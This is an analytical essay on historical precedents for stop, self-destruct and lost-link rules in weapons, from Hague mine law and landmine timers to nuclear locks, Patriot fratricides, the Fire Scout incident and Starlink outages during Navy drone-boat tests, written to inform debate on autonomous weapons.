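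Navies gave up little by accepting these rules. A drifting mine or a live torpedo left floating after a miss can sink the ship that released it, and an enemy might also recover the torpedo and copy it. The safety devices were simple. In many moored mines, the pull of the cable holds a switch closed. If the cable breaks, a spring opens the switch and the mine can't fire, although rust or barnacles may jam the switch.

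The conference was more lenient where a stop would have been a greater military disadvantage. A moored mine may have to guard a harbour for months, so under Article 3, countries at war only have to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless within a limited time. If they can no longer watch the mines, they must announce the danger zone, but only once military needs permit. States whose mines did not meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

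### Two world wars outside the treaty

The convention applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it. Bulgaria fought in the First World War, but the Dutch government's treaty database shows that it signed in 1907 and records no ratification (*Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*). A historical study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907.

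So the law strictly required little of navies, and their practice was poor. Moored mines broke loose in large numbers in both world wars, and some that washed up on neutral coasts were still live. It is hard to know how often a safety switch had failed and how often the navy had not fitted one. Navies probably came closest to following the rule on torpedoes, because they had their own reasons to want spent torpedoes to sink.

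In 1939 Germany began laying magnetic mines, which react to a ship's steel hull without touching it. A treaty on contact mines did not cover them. A stop rule for autonomous weapons could go out of date in the same way if it applied only when a radio link failed.

The same study concludes that the convention nevertheless influenced customary law. The danger it addressed still exists: in March 2022, Turkish and Romanian navy divers had to deal with mines that had drifted across the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

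### Landmines with a time limit

An army that lays mines by hand can map them and fence them off, but aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands within minutes, sometimes over ground that the army's own troops will have to cross a few days later. The United States therefore built scatterable mines that blow themselves up after a time the user selects. Its air-dropped Gator mines could be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. These mines existed well before any treaty required mines to self-destruct.

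The CCW's *Amended Protocol II* (1996) requires scattered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves automatically. As a back-up, each mine must also stop working when an essential part, such as its battery, runs out. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard, 1,000 will be left after a month and ten of those will still work after four months. The back-up therefore has to disable 99% of the mines that the first device failed to destroy. A farmer cannot tell the ten from the other 990, and clearance teams have to treat them all as live. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, the government that controls the territory is responsible for clearance, and it may not be the one that scattered the mines.

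Anti-personnel mines laid by hand do not have to self-destruct if they are inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. An army can therefore choose between monitoring its mines and fitting them with a timer. A stop rule would create a similar choice between staying in contact with a drone and having it stop. But if an enemy attack drives the soldiers away, the protocol excuses the army from fencing and monitoring the area until it regains control, so the mines may stay live with nobody watching them. Armed forces that fear jamming could ask for a similar exception in a rule on autonomous weapons, which would leave the rule with almost no effect.

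Scattered anti-vehicle mines face a looser standard. They need these devices only "to the extent feasible", and should stop working once they no longer serve their military purpose. The United States proposed very similar wording for autonomous weapons in September's treaty talks.

Self-destruct mechanisms have performed worse in the field than in tests. US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put their failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, which would have left about 12 unexploded. But in 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government programmes for Congress, reported that a contractor had found nearly 2,000 in one sector of Kuwait. That is more than 150 times the number implied by the Pentagon's rate for the whole war, though still under 2% of the mines scattered, and many of those left had probably gone dead. The protocol's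 10% limit now looks like a sensible allowance for how such devices perform outside tests.

The protocol also let states put off compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had. Belarus cited this provision in a declaration of March 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

### A ban, and the countries that left it

Many campaigners thought a self-destruct timer was not enough. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. The United States wanted an exception for some of its self-destructing mines and did not join when it failed to get one. People who object to machines choosing targets at all might also think a stop rule is not enough.

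Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left the ban between December 2025 and February 2026, and Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation. Russia never joined. But the five that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so any anti-personnel mines they scatter must have a time limit. When the United States agreed in November 2024 to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, it chose a battery-powered type that stops working within two weeks.

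This suggests that a government under threat will keep a built-in stop longer than it will keep a ban. But the stop restricts these five countries fairly little, because they mainly want to defend their borders, where they can lay mines by hand in fenced areas and watch them. Mines laid this way do not need a timer.

### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Unlike a mine's timer, nuclear weapons depend on a message from headquarters, and that headquarters is likely to be among an enemy's first targets.

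In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers describe what strategists call the "always-never dilemma". Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. Measures that help with one goal tend to make the other harder to meet. If a weapon needs a code from Washington, a rogue officer can't fire it, but a loyal officer can't either once Washington has been destroyed. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons much more tightly than other weapons, which can make the dilemma worse.

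American locks on nuclear weapons began with a worry about allies. In late 1960 members of Congress inspected NATO bases where allied aircraft and missiles carried American warheads. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), told a closed hearing that the United States had only "a token custody" of some of these warheads. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who advised the committee, had suggested an electronic lock with a master control held by Americans, in case someone seized a weapon or a group of colonels revolted.

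On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962):

- to stop a psychotic individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle
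- to make a stolen weapon useless.

He thought the available equipment could help with the first and third but could not fully achieve the last. The most extensive programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

The early locks were crude. The National Security Archive (1962), a research centre that gets official documents declassified, holds a memo apparently written by General Maxwell Taylor after he visited the laboratories. The memo estimates that the simplest lock would cause a delay of two to four hours for an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart. A better design would take several years, could not go into existing weapons, and would need a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time.

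### The generals' objection

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee in September 1962 that the locks were useful in certain areas, but warned that a hurried device could leave US forces "disarmed in effect". He expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war, and did not want American troops to find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or a link had failed. Opponents of a stop rule for drones make the same objection about jamming, which could also cut communications and leave weapons inoperative.

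The committee partly agreed with him. Members had pressed for locks on weapons that allies might seize, but thought that locks on weapons aboard American ships could cause needless obstruction or delay. Holifield said they had wanted protection against saboteurs and spies, not a "fail safe type of thing". Both the generals and the legislators were much more willing to lock weapons that other people might get hold of than weapons that only Americans controlled.

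Wiesner had a good answer to the fear of lost contact. Troops are not supposed to fire a nuclear weapon without an order, and a code can usually get through wherever an order can. If a crisis required it, Washington could also give the combinations to the American custodians in the field, who would then be as ready to act as they were before there were locks. This reassured the armed forces, but it also meant that the strictness of the control depended on who held the code as well as on the hardware. A lock stops a weapon that loses contact only if the custodian beside it doesn't already have the code.

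### Eight zeros

Minuteman missiles were a clearer test of whether the armed forces would accept locks, because they sat in silos in the United States, where no ally could seize them. In August 1963 the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks until a feasibility study was ready.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Bruce Blair (2015), a nuclear-weapons researcher who had served on a Minuteman launch crew, says the missiles had an unlock code, but until 1977 it was 00000000 and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. In reply, Blair cites a technical manual in force in 1973, under which the code switches would normally be set to eight zeros. He adds that the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. The manual is hard to reconcile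 with the Air Force's denial, though it does not prove what every crew did.

The change in 1977 is better documented. Blair quotes a declassified history by Strategic Air Command, which controlled the missiles. The command removed the code from the launch centres and had it sent with the launch order instead, to prevent an unauthorised launch while one of the two crew members slept. According to Blair, the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, so each crew went on alert more often and was officially allowed to nap. On his account, the Air Force had left the lock open for years and accepted a working one when it made the missiles cheaper to run.

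### The Navy's exemption

The Navy resisted locks the longest. Its missile submarines spend months hidden at sea, where radio contact is difficult, and no foreign troops handle their weapons. Admiral Holland, who had worked on nuclear policy for the Navy, wrote in a letter printed in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* that the Navy believed a launch already required too many people for one person to carry it out alone. He thought further devices would be costly and would make selecting and training crews seem less important. Another Naval Submarine League article, apparently written around 1991, warned that locks might make the Trident missile less reliable and so weaken deterrence.

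In 1992 a committee under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick considered coded locks for all US nuclear weapons at sea. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon then added them to its missile submarines, and secondary sources say the work was completed in 1996 or 1997. The Seattle Times' *`Crimson Tide' Vs. Reality* (June 1995) reported that, under one expected change, the combinations to safes on board would have to arrive by radio with the launch order.

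By then American missile submarines had been on patrol for about 35 years. The committee had reported that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. A lock that fails if a headquarters is destroyed is much easier to accept when nobody expects that to happen.

The committee also studied devices that would destroy a nuclear missile or bomb after launch, which are closer to a stop rule for drones. Two of the options were called "active enable" and "active destruct". NTI's summary does not define them, but judging by the names, the first weapon would need a signal to continue and the second would destroy itself when it received one. Much of the report is still secret, and there is little public evidence of what the Pentagon did about this part of it. Commanders would have had an obvious reason to refuse such devices, because an enemy who learnt to send the destruct signal,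 or to block the enabling one, could defeat a whole salvo without shooting anything down.

### Permission in advance

President Eisenhower had earlier taken the opposite approach to lost contact by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 he approved instructions that let air-defence forces use them against bombers attacking US territory. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

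The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* describes this authority as an emergency measure, needed because an attack might disrupt communications. The commander had to make sure that he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation". It allowed him to respond only to specified types of attack, and it lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. Some people now propose preset limits of this kind for autonomous weapons.

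Eisenhower worked hard on the limits. He rewrote loose passages and wanted only six or seven commanders to read the text. But the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks on US forces abroad from conventional ones, as Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without breaking his instructions. Burr thinks this fitted Eisenhower's idea of deterrence, although the president had reservations about it.

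His successors disliked the arrangement but kept it. In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a "thermonuclear holocaust" on his own initiative. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried in 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that such authority was not in the US interest. He nevertheless recommended an updated version to President Johnson in March 1964, and Johnson approved it. Feaver and Geers report that by 1968 the plans included a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, and that Johnson's advisers recommended narrowing them.

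It is unclear when, or whether, the authority ended. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the United States planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976, while the National Security Archive cites studies by Blair indicating that it continued until at least the late 1980s. The government has not disclosed whether any of it remains.

Advance authority also undermines locks. Feaver and Geers explain that a commander who may act after losing all contact must already have everything needed to give a valid order, including the codes. Nobody further down the chain of command could then tell an unauthorised order from a genuine one, so preventing unauthorised use depends on the commander's integrity. Feaver and Geers think the case for advance authority is much stronger for defensive weapons, because these must be used very quickly and carry less danger of escalation. Emil Michael's examples of missile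 defence and base defence would fit this reasoning.

### Letters in a safe

Each nuclear-armed state strikes a slightly different balance between controlling its weapons and guaranteeing retaliation (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019). In Britain, a new prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for each missile submarine. Each letter stays in a safe on board. The captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that nobody else with authority to give orders is left. One check is reportedly whether BBC radio is still broadcasting.

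Accounts usually list four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join an ally's forces. Outsiders cannot confirm which prime ministers have chosen, because officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. British submarines do not need a code from the shore to fire, so a captain can physically carry out any of the four.

A prime minister who wrote "do not retaliate" would in effect impose a stop rule on a submarine that had lost contact. The order would not weaken deterrence as long as it stayed secret. Armed forces could not keep a drone's lost-link behaviour secret in the same way, because an enemy who jams drones every day will soon notice if most of them stop.

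### A system that listened for silence

The Soviet Union went further than Britain or the United States. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand in the West, entered service in 1985. According to the usual account, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. The system would then monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, tremors and radiation. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, permission to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles.

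Writers disagree about how automatic Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, said that people in the bunker made the final decision. Other accounts describe a system that could launch by itself, and the designers seem to have considered a fully automatic version. Feaver and Geers mention it as an example of near-automatic retaliation. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but he did not settle how automatic it was.

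Perimeter was the opposite of a stop rule, because silence from headquarters was one of the conditions for permission to launch. Yarynich argued that this made the world safer, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was false. If he was right about the bunker, even a state that treated silence as a reason to launch still required people to act before a launch could happen.

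### What made armed forces agree

Armed forces accepted these devices most readily when the weapon endangered their own side and the device cost them little in battle.

| Device | Danger to the owner without it | Cost in battle | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo becomes harmless after a miss | Own ships may hit it | Almost none | Agreed in 1907 |
| Moored mine becomes harmless after a set time | Low, if the owner has charted it | High, because a harbour may lose its defences | Only a promise to try |
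| Scattered landmine destroys itself | Own troops may have to cross it | Low, because the user sets the time | Some armies built it before the treaty |
| Lock on a nuclear weapon at an allied base | An ally or intruder may seize it | Some risk that the code won't arrive | Ordered in 1962 over military doubts |
| Lock on a submarine's missiles | Low, in the Navy's view | High, if an attack destroys headquarters | Added in about 1996, after the Cold War |

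Civilian pressure made the most difference in the cases between these extremes. Congress and Kennedy got locks put on weapons in Europe sooner than the generals would have. But the Navy resisted outside critics from the late 1970s, when Holland says their complaints began, until the 1990s. Campaigners won a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States and Russia did not join it.

Reciprocity mattered less when a device imposed little burden. The United States locked its nuclear weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. It could even gain from a rival's locks, and the Kirkpatrick committee suggested sharing some safety and control technology with other countries, case by case. Reciprocity mattered a great deal when a restriction was a heavy burden. Russia's neighbours left the landmine ban because they expected to fight an army that had never accepted it. A reciprocity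 requirement that is too strict can also keep a rule from applying. The 1907 convention applied only if every country in a war was a party, so it never strictly applied.

On this record, armed forces would most readily accept a stop rule for weapons that are likely to fly back armed over friendly troops or unlikely to hit the right target without an operator. They would resist it most for weapons like the radar-hunting munition, which flies over enemy territory and is most useful when the enemy is jamming.

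### Where the comparison breaks down

An enemy can use jamming to cut off many drones at once, possibly when their owner needs them most. It cannot make a torpedo miss by switching on a transmitter, or make a landmine's battery run down early. Nuclear locks are the nearest historical parallel, because an attack on a headquarters could keep the unlocking codes from arriving. The American armed forces resisted these locks for decades on weapons that only Americans held.

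A nuclear lock also differs from a stop rule because it blocks a weapon's use until someone authorizes it, while a stop rule withdraws authorization already given. Wiesner could say that the code would be sent with the order, so the lock would not require a separate message. The commander of the radar-hunting munition gave the order before launch, so a rule requiring continued contact adds a new need for communication.

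No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the locks have never been tested by complaints from a commander who lost a battle because a code failed to arrive. A drone unit in Ukraine could find out within a day how many of its attacks a stop rule had prevented. It could then ask a programmer to remove the rule, which is much easier than removing the self-destruct devices from 10,000 landmines.

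The timer carries over best to autonomous weapons. Jamming can't set it off early, it works when nobody can reach the weapon, and many armies have already used it. But it limits only how long a weapon can go on making a mistake. A timer set for minute 38 would not prevent any attack the munition made in the 26 minutes after it lost contact.

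## How stop and return functions have failed

Every side in this dispute relies on some way to stop the weapon. A stop rule works only if the weapon detects that it has lost contact, and preset limits work only if it stops when it reaches the edge of its permitted area or its time runs out. Even people who want weapons to keep operating without a link usually want commanders to be able to recall them. There seems to be no public record of an autonomous weapon whose lost-link stop failed in battle. The nearest evidence comes from crewed air-defence batteries, a helicopter drone on a test flight and drone boats in exercises.

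### A battery without its radios

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews were deployed to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles such as the HARM, which home in on radars.

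In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

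The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

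The inquiry also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that it was working apart from its battalion. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had no wider picture of the airspace and had not loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a better picture.

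This weapon had degraded communications and kept operating within bad limits set in advance. A stop rule might not have saved the Tornado either, because the weapon's crew believed they were defending themselves, and Scharre thinks a drone that has lost contact might be allowed limited self-defence.

US Central Command found no negligence. It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The remedies in the British summary also mostly concern aircraft and airspace. They include a transponder check after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and closer co-ordination between flight planners and operations staff.

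### Launchers on standby

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders tried to ensure a second look before Patriot fired again after the Tornado shootdown. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later study of the human errors involved. Commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target to attack, but no launcher was ready to fire.

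On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The centre that co-ordinated the batteries agreed. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The system was still in automatic mode, so nothing else prevented it from firing once the launchers were ready. The first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

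Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. But in Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they meant to fire. The halt failed, on Hawley's account, because the person who lifted it did not know what lifting it would do, or, on Central Command's, because the staff lifted it on purpose to shoot at a missile that did not exist. Either way, the standby order delayed firing a little but gave nobody better information.

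Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and says the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit the F/A-18 that happened to be there. Two batteries had reported the same threat, which must have looked like good confirmation, but two radars of the same type may produce the same error. Oktenli's proposal to restore a weapon's permission only after independent confirmation would have the same weakness if the second source shared the first one's faults.

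An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so the crews had one more chance to stop the engagement. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not ending it after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because he doubted that the launch crew ever knew they had fired at an F/A-18.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units needed specific permission for each shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley writes that the decision in effect removed Patriot from the fighting, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Before then, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully. In 1991, one Scud missile that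 a Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A halt as complete as the Air Force's, imposed from the start, might have saved the three airmen but led to many more deaths on the ground.

The board proposed the less drastic step of giving operators more control over major actions, which meant changing the software, displays and training. Patriot's designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, and its operators had learnt to trust it, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 coalition flights. The board also wanted safer corridors for returning aircraft, and it wanted the Pentagon to fix the identification system.

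The Army added oversight to the firing process and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests. He calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew has an override but is unlikely to use it effectively.

### The return that did not start

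On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, its operators lost the link. The helicopter's software should have taken it back to base. Instead it flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, about 40 miles from the city.

Admiral James Winnefeld, who headed North American air defence, was watching from an operations centre. According to CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*, he described three choices: let the helicopter fly over the capital region, let it run out of fuel and hope it crashed in a field, or shoot it down, preferably away from people. Fighters were about to take off when the operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield.

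The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine. The software abandoned the routine and kept the helicopter on course. The operators had done nothing unreasonable. The flaw resembles Oktenli's worry about permissions being recovered too early, because one message was enough to cancel the response to a lost link.

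The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and corrected the software, FlightGlobal (2010) reported, and the helicopter was flying again by 10 October. But in 2011 the Pentagon's chief tester found the helicopter's link so fragile that flights were often delayed or cancelled, according to UAS Vision. The Navy replied that the finding did not reflect later changes. A drone with a fragile link has to rely on its lost-link routine more often.

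The Fire Scout was saved because a second station could contact it. An enemy jamming the link might have blocked that station too, leaving Winnefeld with his three choices. The Register also describes a Reaper, an armed drone, that did not follow its lost-link routine over Afghanistan. Its operators could not regain control, and a US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border. An air force could hardly do the same for 200 small drones.

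A drone that returns may still be unable to land. In March 2012, another Fire Scout returned to the frigate USS Simpson but could not lock on to the ship's landing system. After several attempts, the operators ditched it in the sea a safe distance from the ship, and the crew recovered it that night, according to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*. Planners can prepare for this. A US military plan for the Shadow surveillance drone, published by the digital-rights group EFF, specifies where the aircraft should circle if it loses contact and where it can be ditched.

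### Two dozen boats on one network

In August 2025 the Navy was testing drone boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide. Two dozen boats were left bobbing in the water, and operations stopped for almost an hour. Reuters learnt of this from internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the tests, and Marine Link carried its account as *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The account does not establish whether the boats had instructions to stop or had no new ones to follow.

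The outage was the worst of several disruptions. In tests that April, Starlink had struggled to carry enough data to control several boats and flying drones at once. A Navy safety report concluded that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and also faulted the radios and a network system from two other suppliers. In the weeks before the August outage, the connection dropped intermittently during another series of tests, and the cause was not immediately clear.

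A stop rule can halt a whole fleet at once if its boats share a network. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 24 boats is out of contact 1% of the time. An average of 0.24 boats are then out of contact at any moment, whether or not they share a network. If the boats have separate links that fail independently, all 24 are practically never out of contact at once. If they share one network, they all lose contact together for about 88 hours a year, and under a strict stop rule the whole fleet would stop attacking for those hours. An enemy would also have to disrupt only that network to stop the fleet.

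A second network whose failures were independent of the first's would reduce the 88 hours to less than one. But it would have to carry the whole fleet's traffic as soon as the first one failed, and the April tests suggest it might not be able to.

The network's owner can also cut the connection. Reuters has reported that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory. If a fleet had to stop whenever it lost Starlink, a supplier could halt it without touching its software. The Pentagon would then have good reason to object to the rule, because the June memorandum has a clause against letting companies disable military AI.

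Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks Starlink's wide coverage is worth the risk of an outage. The Navy did not comment, and the Pentagon would say only that it uses several resilient systems. One remedy is to delay the stop. If the boats had been able to keep working for an hour after losing contact, they would have got through the August outage. The delay would add fairly little risk in open sea, but a great deal for a weapon over a town.

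Drone boats can lose contact because the ship controlling them is lost, as well as because the network fails. In October 2026 the Navy sent a drone boat to sea with an aircraft carrier's strike group for the first time, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what happens to such boats if their controlling ship is lost. A rule requiring them to stop would then halt them during a battle that was already going badly.

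### How a halt goes wrong

A halt can fail to start or to last, as with the Fire Scout and, on Hawley's account, the Patriot launchers. It can also start without good reason, as in the Starlink outage, which had nothing to do with the boats or their surroundings. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot, citing a Pentagon test report, says the wire of an operator's headset pressed the space bar and started a Fire Scout's self-destruct function. The blog considered the press coverage sensational, so the danger may have been smaller than it sounds.

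An enemy can make the weapon stop by jamming its communications link or, if the weapon accepts remote stop commands, by forging one. A forged ceasefire order would exploit the same weakness.

Finally, a halt can cause harm even when it works. In a Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled because of a software fault. While officials were trying to fix it, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the sea. Either accident could have been much worse with a live warhead on board. People approach a machine that seems to have stopped, which is dangerous if it has not been disabled.

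An enemy may also reach the halted weapon first. In 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone largely intact after it failed to return to its operators. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Capture is still a concern, though some claims are disputed. *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reports an American denial that a video from Iran showed a US drone boat in flames near the Strait of Hormuz. A captured weapon can reveal a lot, as the unexploded Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia did.

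Most remedies for one of these failures make another more likely.

| Failure | Possible remedy | What the remedy can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| The halt does not start | Add more triggers, or react after a shorter silence | More needless halts, and an easier job for a jammer |
| The halt starts needlessly | Wait longer, or require two signs of trouble | More time for wrong attacks that nobody can stop |
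| An enemy sends a false stop command | Accept only coded commands | A genuine command may fail if the code is missing or out of date |
| The halted weapon drifts or lands where an enemy can take it | Make it return or destroy itself | Armed drones flying towards their own side, or accidental explosions |

Combining two detectors can reduce either missed losses of contact or needless halts, but it increases the other. Suppose that each detector misses 1% of real losses and gives a false alarm on 1% of flights, and that their errors are independent. If the weapon halts when either detector reports a loss, it misses only 0.01% of real losses but halts needlessly on 1.99% of flights. If it halts only when both report one, it misses 1.99% of real losses but halts needlessly on only 0.01% of flights. A commander hunting warships would probably require both reports, and one whose drones were flying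 near a town would have them halt on either.

Better detectors can reduce both errors, so the trade-off is not absolute. A weapon can also halt only some functions, as Oktenli proposes. A boat could stop attacking but keep steering, so that it doesn't drift towards the enemy or lie in another boat's path. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could step in. The commanders who put the launchers on standby were trying to add one that the designers had left out.

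### What tests can find

Testers could have found the Fire Scout's flaw if they had known to look for it. The Navy had flown the helicopters for about 1,000 hours without discovering it, because it appeared only if a command arrived at exactly the wrong instant. If that happened in one link failure out of 100, there would be about a 61% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) that the flaw would not appear in 50 link failures. Engineers who cut the link and sent commands at every moment around the cut-off might find it in an afternoon.

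Overload is also easy to test for if the test uses the whole fleet. The April 2025 trials showed that Starlink struggled with several vehicles at once, which a trial with one boat would probably have missed.

Known faults can go unfixed. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's identification system had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and it was puzzled that nobody had produced a robust fix. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), engineers also knew about the software error behind the missed Scud in 1991. Patriot's tracking became less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. The engineers had written a correction but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed crews would not leave the system on for so long.

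Ding argues that such accidents often begin years earlier, when contractors design software with little advice from the people who will use it, and crews don't try it until it is too late to change much. An experienced Patriot operator might have asked at the design stage what would happen if launchers went from standby to ready in automatic mode.

Tests are worst at predicting what people will do when surprised. Ding cites government auditors who examined trials of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, in the 1980s. In those trials, threats always came from a predictable area, and crews could tell roughly when a test attack would begin because they saw other aircraft leave just before it. In July 1988 an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported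 that it was descending.

Hawley likewise found that errors like Patriot's in 2003 were most likely to recur when a test departed from its script. A useful test of a stop function would therefore cut the link without warning the crew, restore it halfway through an attack, and check whether the crew knew what the weapon was still allowed to do.

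## Ending a war when some units cannot be reached

Even if every weapon has a working stop function, a war does not end until something triggers those functions on both sides at about the same time. A ceasefire stops only the forces that hear of it and obey. Governments had this problem long before autonomous weapons, because some ships, submarines and soldiers were out of contact when the fighting ended.

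### Twenty-four ships after the surrender

Robert E. Lee surrendered the main Confederate army on 9 April 1865, and the other large Confederate armies had surrendered by early June. The Confederate raider Shenandoah was then in the far north Pacific, hunting American whaling ships. In one week in late June it captured 24 of them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War*.

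The whalers' crews had told the raider's officers some of the news. William Whittle, the second-in-command, was inclined to believe that Richmond had fallen but not that Lee had surrendered his whole army. The captain, James Waddell, preferred to rely on a proclamation from early April in which the Confederate president promised a new phase of the struggle. On 2 August a British ship brought the same news, and Waddell believed it, presumably partly because the British captain, unlike the whalers, had nothing to gain by lying. He disarmed the Shenandoah at once, 115 days after Lee's surrender.

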